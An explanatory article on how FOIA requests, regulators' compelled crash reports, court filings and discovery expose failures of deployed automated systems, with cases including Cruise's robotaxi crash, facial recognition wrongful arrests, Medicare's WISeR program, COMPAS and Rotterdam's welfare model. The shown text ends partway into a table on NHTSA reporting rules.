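# Public records, court filings and litigation discovery as evidence on deployed AI failures

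## How failures of automated systems enter the public record

Automated systems drive taxis, match faces for police forces, guide surgeons' instruments and score job applicants. When one fails, the people who know most about the failure usually work for the company that built the system or the organisation that runs it, and they decide how much to disclose. But some failures become known when a reporter, researcher or opposing lawyer obtains a police crash report, a report that a regulator demanded, or documents from an injured person's lawsuit. These documents provide evidence about AI in daily use that companies have not chosen to publish.

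The developer of an AI system is the company that builds it, and the deployer is the company or agency that uses it. A robotaxi firm that runs its own fleet is both. A police department that buys face recognition software is only the deployer. It may hold a log of every search its officers ran, while the vendor keeps the results of the software's accuracy tests. Anyone looking for evidence therefore has to work out which organization holds each record.

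### Self-reports, compelled reports and third-party records

Suppose a car hits a cyclist while steering itself. The company posts a statement on its website. This is a self-report, because the company chose whether to publish it and what to include. If a rule obliges the company to file an account of the crash with a road safety regulator, it also produces a compelled report. The company still picks the words, but the regulator sets the questions and the deadline, and a false answer can be a crime. The police officer at the scene writes a third-party record, meaning a record made by someone other than the developer or deployer. The officer has no stake in the car's reputation, but may have no way to tell whether software or a person was driving.

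A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 shows how much such accounts can differ from what happened. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi built and run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, failed to detect her underneath, and pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her more than 20 feet. Cruise's first public explanations did not acknowledge the dragging, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

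Cruise also left the dragging out of the report it had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, which required a written description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise filed the report the next day and did not correct the omission in a further report ten days after the crash, although its employees had by then given NHTSA a video that showed the dragging. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a press release from federal prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, gives these details. Smith (2024) points out that Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that defers prosecution.

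The prosecutors' account is a third-party record, but it drew partly on information from Cruise. They credited the company with sharing information that the government could not otherwise have had, including the findings of an internal investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired. Cruise made the firm's report public. Although it is a self-report, it is very detailed, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses it and its partly redacted technical annex to reconstruct the crash second by second. The lawyers had stressed that there would have been no accident without the human driver. Koopman found from the same material that the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, and that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided any contact with her. No police officer at the roadside could have recovered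 those figures. Readers who know who wrote a record know who controlled its contents, but they cannot judge from authorship alone how complete or accurate it is.

### Requests for government records

A public records request is a legal demand for documents that a government body holds. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 governs requests to US federal agencies. *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (Barczewski, 2024), written for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes the procedure. Anyone may make a request, including companies and foreign nationals. The request must describe the records well enough for staff to find them with reasonable effort. The agency then has 20 business days, or 30 in unusual circumstances, to decide whether to comply. The deadline covers only the decision, and the documents must follow "promptly". If the agency refuses,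 the requester must normally appeal within the agency before suing in federal court, where a judge can order release. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can go straight to court.

The law covers "agency records", which the Supreme Court has defined as material that an agency created or obtained and that it controls when the request arrives. A document that a company wrote can therefore become public once an agency has it on file. But an agency does not have to create a record to answer a question, and a document that it had a right to obtain but never did is not an agency record. So if a contract entitles an agency to a vendor's error logs but the agency has never asked for them, it will usually have no logs to release.

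Nine exemptions allow agencies to withhold material. Those most likely to matter for automated systems protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information, internal deliberations, personal privacy, and law enforcement techniques. An agency must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, which is why many released documents have passages blacked out, or redacted. Since 2016, an agency can rely on an exemption only if it can foresee some harm from disclosure or if another law forbids release.

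Federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 FOIA requests in fiscal year 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). They decided 824,767 requests on the merits, granting 18.9% in full and 74.8% in part and refusing 6.3% outright. They closed almost as many requests for procedural reasons, most often because they found no records. Simple requests took 49 days on average. The backlog of overdue requests grew by 27% in a year, to 339,671, while the number of full-time FOIA staff at 25 large agencies fell by 16%, as the federal FOIA ombudsman, OGIS, reported in *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

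These totals are a poor guide to requests about AI, because the Department of Homeland Security received 60% of all requests. For example, the exemption for trade secrets and commercial information made up only 0.68% of the exemptions that agencies cited, but agencies are likely to cite it far more often when someone asks for a vendor's technical documents.

FOIA does not cover state or local government, so a request to a city police force or a state motor vehicle department falls under that state's law. Welsh's *Autonomous vehicle incident reports* (2022), on the request-filing site MuckRock, contains the full correspondence for one such request. On December 13, 2022, Ben Welsh asked the California Department of Motor Vehicles for every report about autonomous vehicles that members of the public had submitted through its online form. State law gave the department ten days. After two reminders,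 it replied that it had no record of the request and opened it as a new one in January. It then took a 14-day extension and released the file on February 2, 2023, 51 days after the original request. Staff had blacked out names, phone numbers, licence plates and email addresses, giving as one reason that people might otherwise stop sending reports.

Some records are available without a request. FOIA requires agencies to post online any released record that people have requested three or more times. Some regulators also publish the reports they collect as searchable data, including NHTSA for crashes involving automated driving and the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices.

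All these routes start with a government body. FOIA does not apply to private businesses, according to the Census Bureau's *FOIA Request Process FAQs*. But the public can request what a company has submitted to an agency unless an exemption applies, according to FindLaw's *Your Right to Federal Records*. A private system therefore appears in public records only when an agency, a regulator or a court is involved. For example, a hiring tool that one private firm sells to another can reject thousands of applicants without creating any record that an outsider could request.

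The United Kingdom's Freedom of Information Act 2000 similarly covers public authorities, which have 20 working days to respond, but excludes most private companies. Mandatory reporting could in principle provide information about more private systems. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require companies to report AI incidents to authorities, but only the most serious or safety-critical ones (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*).

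### What a lawsuit brings out, and when

FOIA does not cover federal courts, but their case files are open to the public. The National Archives' *FOIA Resources* explains that anyone who registers and pays a fee can read a case's docket, the running file of its documents, through the online service PACER. State courts follow state rules.

A civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the injury, says how the defendant caused it and asks the court for a remedy. Everything in a complaint is an allegation. The plaintiff's lawyers usually write it before they have seen any of the defendant's internal files, and no judge or jury has yet tested its claims. This matters in AI cases because the complaint is the easiest document to obtain and the one reporters tend to quote.

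The defendant generally has 21 days to answer the complaint or file a motion to dismiss. In that motion, it can argue that the court has no jurisdiction, that the plaintiff has shown no injury connected to the dispute, or that the complaint doesn't describe a legal wrong. When judges consider that last argument, they generally assume the alleged facts are true and ask whether they would support a legal claim. A ruling that lets the case proceed is therefore not a finding that the system failed.

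In discovery, the next stage, each side must hand over relevant documents, data and testimony. Lawyers also question witnesses under oath in depositions, which a court reporter records word for word, according to the U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. Discovery is the main way a private person can force a developer to disclose its internal files. The public sees little of this material directly. The U.S. Courts guide for reporters warns that journalists have no right to attend depositions and that the evidence the parties exchange is not part of the trial record. A judge may also issue a protective order that limits who can see the material.

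Discovery material mostly becomes public when someone uses it in court. After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that no dispute of fact requires one. With these motions, lawyers file the emails, test results and deposition extracts that support their case, and outsiders can read them in the case file unless the court has sealed them. At a trial, witnesses testify in open court, and the jury decides whether the plaintiff's claims are more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

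The overwhelming majority of cases end before trial, through a judge's order or a settlement, and a settlement often keeps both the evidence and the sum paid out of public view. Defendants can settle at any stage, and a company with damaging documents has a reason to settle before a motion or a trial exposes them. The court record may well be least complete for the cases with the strongest evidence.

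The prospect of discovery also affects what companies write down. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that a frank internal account of how an AI system caused harm is what a plaintiff's lawyer would hope to find, so the firms best placed to explain failures have a motive not to document them. McGregor bases this argument on eight years of experience and does not try to measure the effect. McGregor adds that many companies do collect user complaints and bug reports that serve some of the same purpose without being labeled "incidents".

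### Incident databases

An incident database is a public catalogue of reported AI harms. Its compilers work mostly from others' published accounts and group those about the same event into one entry. McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, modelling it on aviation's systematic study of accidents. By September 2026, its entry numbers had reached 1697.

Of the five newest entries on its front page that month, four rested on news stories and one on a district attorney's press release. One of the news stories, from Switzerland, reported that a man had used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on children, a detail the newspaper took from the indictment. A database entry can therefore draw on a court document indirectly, through the details a reporter chose to include. Another entry concerned a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence plate reader system to monitor his estranged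 wife. The story dated from October 2022, almost four years before the database added it. The harm came from a person misusing the system, and there was no sign that the system itself had malfunctioned.

The database's contents depend heavily on where its editors look. It added 148 entries between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that the cluster came from a deliberate search of Kosovo's local press, and warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur. In the previous quarter, Atherton had similarly searched Balkan and Southeastern European news sources for incidents the database had missed.

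Few incidents in the database have a recorded company response. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) covers 962 incidents and their 4,743 reports. Only 48 of the incidents, about 5%, were tagged with a response, meaning an acknowledgement from a developer, deployer or other party. The paper cautions that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics, so the 5% figure applies to the database and not to companies in general.

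The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger monitor that also draws on the media, described in its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026). In October 2026 it listed about 18,579 incidents and hazards. That total depends on a broad definition of a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. One entry that month was a news story about officials warning that AI might widen economic inequality. There was no broad agreement on what counts as an AI "incident" as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), so totals from different catalogues are not comparable.

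Some catalogues also draw on others. The tracker in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) takes its reports from the AI Incident Database and uses language models to sort them into categories. A trend that appears in both is not independently confirmed, because both rely on the same news coverage.

Press coverage can establish that something went wrong and who was harmed, but it seldom identifies the technical cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that existing incident databases usually lack the material an investigator would want, such as an AI agent's activity logs, its browsing history or the reasoning it wrote out before acting. Developers and deployers hold that material, and the people who run the databases cannot compel them to release it.

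## Public records requests to agencies that use automated systems

Police can run a picture of an unknown suspect through face recognition software, which compares the face with a database of mug shots, driver's license photos or images from the web and returns the most similar faces. Scientists have not agreed on how alike two faces must be to count as a match, so products differ in how many candidates they return. An officer then decides whether one of the candidates is the suspect. Most departments do not have to report that they use the software, and few keep records of its use. Much of what outsiders know about its failures comes from reporters who requested the records that exist.

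### The Washington Post's requests to police departments

*Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (The Washington Post, 2024) draws on six months of requests for internal records from more than 100 police departments that had publicly acknowledged using facial recognition software. More than 40 departments provided data on their use, and 30 provided incident reports and arrest warrants covering more than 1,000 cases over four years.

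For *Arrested by AI* (January 2025), Washington Post reporters looked for arrests based on face recognition alone. They used government contracts, news stories and their own records requests to identify 75 police departments that use the software. Forty of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Seventeen of those gave too little detail to tell whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Among the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own written policies.

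Fifteen of 23 is 65%, but this is not an estimate for American police in general, because the 75 departments were the ones reporters could find rather than a random sample. Clearview AI, a leading vendor, has told potential investors that 3,100 police departments use its tools, and it does not publicly identify most of them. Even if all 75 departments were Clearview customers, they would make up about 2.4% of that total.

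The drop from 75 departments to 40 could bias the result in either direction. Some departments may have withheld arrest records because they were embarrassing, while others may have had no such arrests to report. The drop from 40 to 23 came from poor record-keeping. If all 17 departments with uninformative records had corroborated every match, the share with at least one uncorroborated arrest would be 15 of 40, or 38%. If each had made at least one such arrest, the share would be 32 of 40, or 80%. Including the 35 departments that shared no arrest records in the same way widens the range to between 20% and 89% of the original 75.

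These figures also count departments, not arrests. A single uncorroborated arrest puts a department among the 15, so a busy department is more likely to be included than a less busy one with the same practices. Calculating how often police make such arrests would require the total number of arrests that followed a match, with enough detail to judge whether each was corroborated.

The result also depends on what counts as independent evidence. In several of the cases, officers had compared the two photos themselves or shown the suspect's photo to a witness, and the Post counted neither step as independent. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness errors, explained that a witness may add little because the software looks for people who resemble the culprit, and a witness who sees its candidate in a lineup may well pick that person for the same reason. Some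 departments disagreed and told the Post that officers can judge whether two photos show the same person. Wells's argument seems stronger, since people are poor at telling apart unfamiliar faces that look alike.

The Post also counted at least eight people whom police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match, six of them already known from other news coverage. All eight cases were dismissed. The Post thought these were probably a small sample, and by June 2026 CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen.

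The software correctly identified at least one person on this list. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau in July 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 check, and he spent three days in jail. The software had correctly matched him to the man in the bank's surveillance video, but the video showed him cashing a legitimate $1,500 check. A bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip. An accuracy test would count that search as a success. The failure is visible only in the case documents, which prosecutors shared with the Post.

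### The arrest of Christopher Gatlin

The other new case shows how much a full file can reveal. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis. Feldman suffered a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. Months later, Matthew Shute, a county transit detective, uploaded a still from a blurry surveillance video to a program that searches more than 250,000 local mug shots. The man in the still wore a hood and a surgical mask that hid part of his face. According to the program's user manual, only high-quality images produce accurate candidates. The program returned several names, and Shute built a case against one of them, Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent ties to the scene.

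In August 2021 detectives showed Feldman six photos, and a police body camera recorded the session. Feldman put Gatlin's photo in the discard pile and pointed to another man. He then wavered between the two, and St. Louis city detective Matthew Welle encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap. Feldman picked Gatlin. Police had no other evidence when they filed a complaint six days later. They wrote that Gatlin "has been identified" but did not explain how. Gatlin could not pay a $75,000 cash bond. He spent 16 months in jail, in part because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release.

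Gatlin's public defender, Brooke Lima, learned about the software from a mention in the police report. The same file also referred to the video, but the prosecutor noticed only when an officer brought it up in a deposition months after the arrest. Judge Brian May watched the video at a hearing in February 2024 and immediately ruled that the identification could not be used. Lima asked there whether Shute considered this a reliable way to identify a suspect. "I do not," Shute answered. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month, and Gatlin sued the agencies and officers in January 2025. The county police told the Washington Post that they train officers to find corroborating evidence and require a supervisor to review cases in which face recognition helps lead to an arrest.

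The manual, the policy, the video and the hearing transcript let a reader follow the error step by step. The software produced a weak lead from a bad image. The city's policy described such results as "nonscientific" and barred officers from relying on them alone, but Shute went ahead, and Welle steered the only witness. A better image or a properly run lineup might have prevented the arrest. The records provide no basis for estimating how often the program returns the wrong person, or how often detectives using it catch the mistake.

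### What police told the people they arrested

Lima was lucky to find the software mentioned in a police report. The vast majority of the defendants and lawyers the Post reached for its 2024 article did not know that police had used face recognition. To establish this, the reporters matched the departments' internal records of searches with court files for the same arrests and checked whether the public documents mentioned the software.

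Officers who found a suspect through face recognition often gave a different account of how they had done so. In Pflugerville, Texas, police wrote that they had learned a shoplifting suspect's name "by utilization of investigative databases". A detective in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, swore in an affidavit that "a credible source" had pointed to Quran Reid, but the source was face recognition software. Reid, an Atlanta man, then spent six days in jail over purses stolen in a state he said he had never visited. In Coral Springs, Florida, each search result came with a printed instruction not to document the lead.

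The most detailed figures come from Miami, where police have logged their searches since 2020. Over four years the department made 2,500 searches, in cases that led to at least 186 arrests and over 50 convictions. Police disclosed their use of the software to about one in 16 of the people they arrested. But in some cases that the log listed as a "Positive ID", the victim already knew the suspect. The department explained that officers sometimes use the software to find a known person's social media accounts. The 186 arrests therefore include some in which the software did not identify anyone.

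Five departments gave the Washington Post reasons for not disclosing their use of the software. Pflugerville's spokeswoman called it one of many tools, which officers do not normally list in a report. Others said they never arrest anyone on a match alone and so have nothing to disclose. Coral Springs said it would reveal the source of a lead if asked in a criminal proceeding, which is little help to a defendant who does not know to ask. Disclosure seems workable, because documents from Arvada, Colorado, showed that police there had disclosed every use since a 2022 state law required it. After seeing the Post's findings, Miami's police and prosecutors announced that they would require clearer disclosure, though the prosecutors would not commit to reviewing all 186 cases.

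This secrecy also affects the count of wrongful arrests, because people who never learn about a match cannot attribute their arrest to it. The known cases therefore come disproportionately from places where someone accidentally disclosed the match or a lawyer uncovered it.

### Lipps, Osorio and the courts in 2026

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Police arrested her in July 2025, and she spent almost four of those months in a Tennessee jail, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). *Innocent grandmother spends more than 5 months in jail for AI error* (Gall, 2026), citing records that the broadcaster WDAY had obtained, reported that the case against her failed when her lawyer obtained bank records showing that she had been shopping in Tennessee at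 the time.

Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said at a press conference that the separate West Fargo department had run the search, using Clearview, and found "a potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps". PPC Land reported that Fargo's officers then took what Zibolski called additional investigative steps independent of AI, but nobody from the department contacted Lipps before the arrest. Anyone who asked Fargo for a log of its own searches might therefore have received nothing, even though the arrest began with West Fargo's match. The Post had found officers in Austin and San Francisco, two cities that ban police use of facial recognition, quietly asking neighboring agencies to run searches for them, so a requester in such places has to guess which department holds the log.

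Lipps's lawyers ran into this problem of scattered records. While preparing the case, one of them, Eric Rice, said that some agencies had provided the records the lawyers requested and others had not, according to Kramer, in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*. Lipps sued in September 2026. The complaint alleges that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it, according to McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. It also alleges that the picture police searched came from a fake ID, and that Lipps differed from the woman in the bank videos in build, facial features and tattoos. The city told reporters that it does not comment on pending litigation, according to A&E. The two sides appear to disagree mainly about what Fargo's additional steps amounted to,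 and the department's case notes should help settle that.

A court in Kentucky has already ruled on a similar question. The Post's 2025 investigation included four arrests by police in Florence that the department had not independently corroborated. One of the four people had pleaded guilty to theft, and the other cases were still open. Local prosecutor Louis Kelly told the Post that officers must be allowed "to use common sense and available methods". Florence police had also arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024. It is unclear whether his arrest was one of the four. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check.

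Osorio sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer. On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Kilmer has denied wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, which shields officials from many damages claims unless they violated clearly established law. He argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation, but Meredith rejected that defense for now. The judge also saw good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he reached his conclusion. The ruling did not decide the facts, so Kilmer may still win.

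A ruling in Michigan went the other way. In August 2025, Judge Levy found that a woman named Woodruff, who had sued a Detroit officer over her arrest, had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that she had committed a crime. Face recognition had led police to put Woodruff's photo in a lineup, and a carjacking victim had picked it out, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal. The two cases seem to differ largely in that witness. If Wells is right, a lineup built around the software's candidate is weaker evidence than it looks, and Gatlin's case shows how it can go wrong.

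### Medicare's WISeR program

Police departments mostly use face recognition to find suspects, while other agencies use automated systems to help decide who gets a benefit. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Providers in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington now need advance approval, known as prior authorization, if they want assurance that Medicare will pay for any of 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. Six private companies use AI to help review the requests.

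The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the program's current design, asked CMS for records on January 29, 2026. EFF's *FOIA Request* (2026) cited the risk of unwarranted or discriminatory delays and denials. It sought the vendors' contracts, any tests of their software for accuracy, bias or hallucination (invented output), and any audits of the program. CMS missed two deadlines to respond, according to EFF's account in Courthouse News. EFF sued on March 25, and in September, about eight months after its request, it published the first batch of about 1,000 pages that CMS had handed over. It released more than 800 further pages on October 27 (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*).

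CMS expects an answer to each request within 72 hours. In the September batch, EFF found status reports showing that the companies missed this limit for a significant number of requests and left one unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, denied more than it approved. Doctors' offices in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited for an answer.

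According to EFF's list of the records, many of these status reports came from the contractors that ordinarily process Medicare claims. As third-party records of the vendors' performance, they are more useful than the vendors' own assurances. The doctors' comments are less useful because they came from a feedback form, which providers with complaints are more likely to fill in.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, warned CMS that its software lacked some functions and was not fully tested. The company said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. In the released records, Innovaccer blamed changing requirements and a lack of time. CMS went ahead on schedule. This makes it harder to blame AI for the early trouble, since approving every request involves no judgment by a model, and a broken web portal can cause a delay of several weeks.

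The October records include warnings that CMS sent to four of the six vendors from January to March, which Hanson describes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. Genzeon accepted "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes. CMS wrote to Zyter, in Arizona, after learning that providers and patients had received no decision letters for prior authorization requests. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said the problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. CMS questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following guidance. It threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments because the company's portal had missed an extended deadline. Hanson found no written replies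 from Virtix or Innovaccer in the release.

CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). The released letters are good evidence that the agency was supervising its vendors. They also show that CMS knew of serious problems within weeks of the launch, long before the public could read about them.

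The companies' pay is the most contested part of the program. A vendor that denies a request or a claim earns a share of the money Medicare saves. To calculate the payment for a denied request, CMS takes the average regional cost of the service and applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. EFF found in an internal reporting guide that low scores for quality cut payments by only 5% to 10%, so a vendor with poor accuracy could keep at least 90% of its fee for each denial that stands.

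CMS had not commented on the October release when Hanson's article appeared. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) points out that the agency's published description of the program is its standing response, though it predates the release. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* states that a licensed clinician must review every denial and that the program does not change what Medicare covers. Providers can resubmit a request as often as they like. The vendor bears the cost of each new review and loses its payment if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the denial. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a vendor.

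These rules give vendors a reason to avoid denials that providers will contest, but they offer much less protection to a patient whose doctor gives up after the first refusal. EFF doubts that clinicians have the time and authority to overrule the software, and it cites research in which automated recommendations swayed human decisions. The records released so far do not resolve this, which would require data on how long the clinicians spend on each case and how often they reject the software's recommendation.

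As Hanson notes, the October letters also do not show that patients lost care they needed. Bad software could cause a high denial rate, but so could incomplete paperwork or many requests that fail Medicare's criteria, and CMS chose these services because it suspected waste. Having independent doctors review a sample of denials would help separate these explanations. EFF had asked for tests of accuracy and bias, but its list of released records includes none. The list does include the companies' applications, in which vendors describe their own products. CMS is still producing documents, so tests could still appear.

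### California's inventory of high-risk systems

EFF knew what to ask for because CMS had announced WISeR, but requesters often do not know that a system exists. California tries to address this by having state agencies report their use of "high-risk" automated decision systems to the state technology department every year. Agencies declared none in 2025 and six in 2026, some of which they had failed to report the year before (Johnson, 2026, *California admits using high-risk AI*).

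The jump from zero to six therefore reflects, at least in part, better reporting and not just new systems. Agencies must report to an inventory like this, but each decides whether its own system meets the definition. An agency can leave out a tool that it considers mere assistance to its staff, and lawmakers and reporters then have no entry to ask about. The Post looked for departments in contracts and news coverage instead of relying on such declarations. The same method could test whether California's count of six is right.

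### COMPAS: scores and outcomes for thousands of people

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of COMPAS, a tool from Northpointe that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts use such scores in decisions about bail and sentencing. Through a public records request to the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 18,000 people from 2013 and 2014. It kept the people scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth with court and jail records to see who had committed a new offense within two years.

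This gave it both a prediction and an outcome for 7,214 people, so it could calculate error rates. A false positive here is a person with a medium or high score who did not reoffend, and a false negative is a person with a low score who did.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positives, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
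| False negatives, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that the last row was the one to look at, because a judge who sees a score wants to know what it implies about the person in court. That row shows that a medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The company attributed the gap in false positives to the groups' different rates of reoffending, shown in the first row.

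The arithmetic supports part of Northpointe's reply. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of people with a medium or high score who reoffend, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that these quantities are bound together:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups reoffend at different rates (*p*) and a tool has the same positive predictive value (PPV) for both, its false positive and false negative rates (FPR and FNR) cannot both be equal across the groups, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. Any tool that met Northpointe's standard of equal PPV would therefore fail ProPublica's standard of equal error rates. This does not show that the unequal burden is acceptable. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as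 white defendants to have a medium or high score. We cannot determine from the data which error matters more, because that is a question about justice.

ProPublica published its data, so others could check its work. Matias Barenstein later found that ProPublica had applied the two-year cutoff incorrectly, keeping too many people who reoffended. The error raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45% but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. No reanalysis could correct for offenses missing from the police records because police never detected them. If officers watch one group more closely, that group will appear to reoffend more. The sheriff's records also contained scores but not the formula behind them. Northpointe kept the formula secret, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court did not require the company to reveal it.

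### Rotterdam: the model itself

Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom based in the Netherlands, obtained the formula in another case. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to rank welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and it investigated many of those with high scores. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. Lighthouse used freedom of information requests to seek details of such systems across Europe. Most agencies refused to share anything as revealing as Rotterdam did. The city handed over code and documentation, and later, facing possible legal action, the model file. The reporters also obtained the data on past investigations used to train the model. They published the results with the magazine *WIRED* in 2023.

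With a working copy of the model, the reporters could change a single input in a person's record, such as gender, and see how the score changed. The model took 315 inputs about each person, including age, gender, family situation, command of Dutch and caseworkers' notes. The reporters found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch tended to raise a person's score. The model used only whether a caseworker had written something in a given field, not what the note said, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

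Lighthouse could change a single input, such as gender, and see how the score changed. ProPublica could not do this with COMPAS. A higher false positive rate for one group might come from its criminal records or from some other input, and the scores alone do not show which. But inputs tend to go together in real life, so a record in which only the gender has changed may describe a kind of person who is rare in Rotterdam. The reporters therefore also built profiles of more typical recipients and compared their scores.

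The city had stopped using the model in 2021, after its audit office criticized it, and the later disclosure was unusually candid for a public body. Even so, the model file could not show what investigators did with a list of names or what happened to the people on it. Finding that out requires case files like those the Post collected.

### What each kind of record allows one to infer

A case file is best for working out why one decision went wrong, including mistakes that people made before or after the software ran. It can also disprove a general assurance. For example, a file documenting one uncorroborated arrest refutes a department's claim that it never makes such arrests. But people usually obtain a case file because something has already gone wrong, so even a large collection of these files can't show how often failures occur.

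A dataset can give an error rate if it covers everyone the system assessed and records what happened to them. Broward County's scores came close to meeting these conditions. Miami's log lists searches, but calculating an error rate would also require a reliable record of whether each candidate was the right person. Convictions can't replace that record, because a guilty plea doesn't prove that the match was correct. The WISeR records have a similar gap because they contain counts of denials but no independent finding on which denials were wrong.

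With a model file, an outsider can run hypothetical cases through the model to isolate which inputs affect the output. To calculate an error rate, the outsider still needs real cases with known outcomes. The file must also be the version the agency was using at the time in question, which matters more when a vendor updates its software often.

A requester can generally demand only the records an agency holds, which depend heavily on how the agency bought the system. Rotterdam had a copy of its model and could release it. A department that sends pictures to Clearview's online service holds at most its own search records, since the company keeps the software and the image database. An agency could hold more if its contracts required the vendor to deliver test results, logs and a copy of the model. It would have to add this requirement before signing, when no one has yet been harmed and few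 people are likely to ask for these records.

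## Crash reports held by regulators and police

Public agencies often hold little information about the software they buy, but a road safety regulator can order companies to write reports that would not otherwise exist. NHTSA has required these reports since 2021 for crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving, and it publishes most of their contents online. California has collected its own reports on self-driving test cars since 2014. Companies write both kinds of report. Police officers also report many of the same crashes, usually without knowing whether software was steering. Some of the best evidence therefore comes from comparing a company's report with the police account.

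### The Standing General Order

In June 2021, NHTSA first served its Standing General Order on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). Only companies that NHTSA has served must report crashes. The version now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025 and runs until April 2028.

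The rules depend on how much of the driving the system does. A Level 2 driver assistance system can steer and control speed together, but the driver must stay alert throughout. Tesla's Autopilot and, despite its name, Full Self-Driving (FSD) are Level 2 systems in the cars Tesla sells to the public. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving, at least under some conditions.

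For both types, a company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if the car rejected it. This window stops a company from leaving out a crash because the driver took the wheel or the software disengaged just before impact. A system reported as "engaged" may therefore not have been driving when the car hit something.

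| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
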